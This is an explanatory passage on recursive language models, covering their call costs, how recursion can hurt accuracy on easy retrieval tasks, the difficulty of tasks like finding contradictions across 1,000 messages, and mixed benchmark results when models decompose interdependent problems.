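Since a short program can make thousands of calls, costs vary widely. In the 2025 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an OOLONG problem cost an average of 14 cents with plain GPT-5 and 43 cents with the RLM, whose costs had a standard deviation of 85 cents. When the calls could also split their own pieces, the average cost rose to $1.10, but the score rose only from 56.0 to 56.5. On OOLONG-Pairs, allowing three levels of recursion instead of one raised the score from 58 to 76 and the cost only from 33 to 39 cents.

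Recursion can also harm performance on easy problems. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tested recursion with DeepSeek V3.2 on finding one item in a long text. Accuracy fell from 100 to 70 per cent, and the time per problem rose from 3.6 to as much as 344.5 seconds, though each condition had only 20 problems. The root model must also be good at writing these programs. On the eight harder benchmarks, Qwen3 30B averaged 22.6 as a plain model and 15.3 as an untrained RLM.

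Other tasks don't divide into independent pieces. Suppose the question is which of the 1,000 messages contradict each other. The messages form 499,500 pairs, and 50 separate batches of 20 would cover only 9,500 of them, or about 2 per cent. Comparing every batch with every other would cover all the pairs but take 1,225 calls. On OOLONG-Pairs, a program can avoid these comparisons by labelling each item once and forming the pairs from the labels. Labelling messages one at a time doesn't reveal which ones contradict each other, however. On a benchmark that includes finding contradictions, RLM-27B made an average of 614 calls per problem and scored 39.8.

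Sometimes there is a good way to split a problem, but the model doesn't find it. The 2025 paper also tested GPT-5.2 on long problems made of interdependent subproblems. Using it as an RLM raised its score from 53.6 to 86.7 per cent on logic and from 36.6 to 93.0 on chess, but lowered it from 26.0 to 5.6 on mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 on computer science. When the prompt explained how to decompose the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0 and the computer science score to 46.0.
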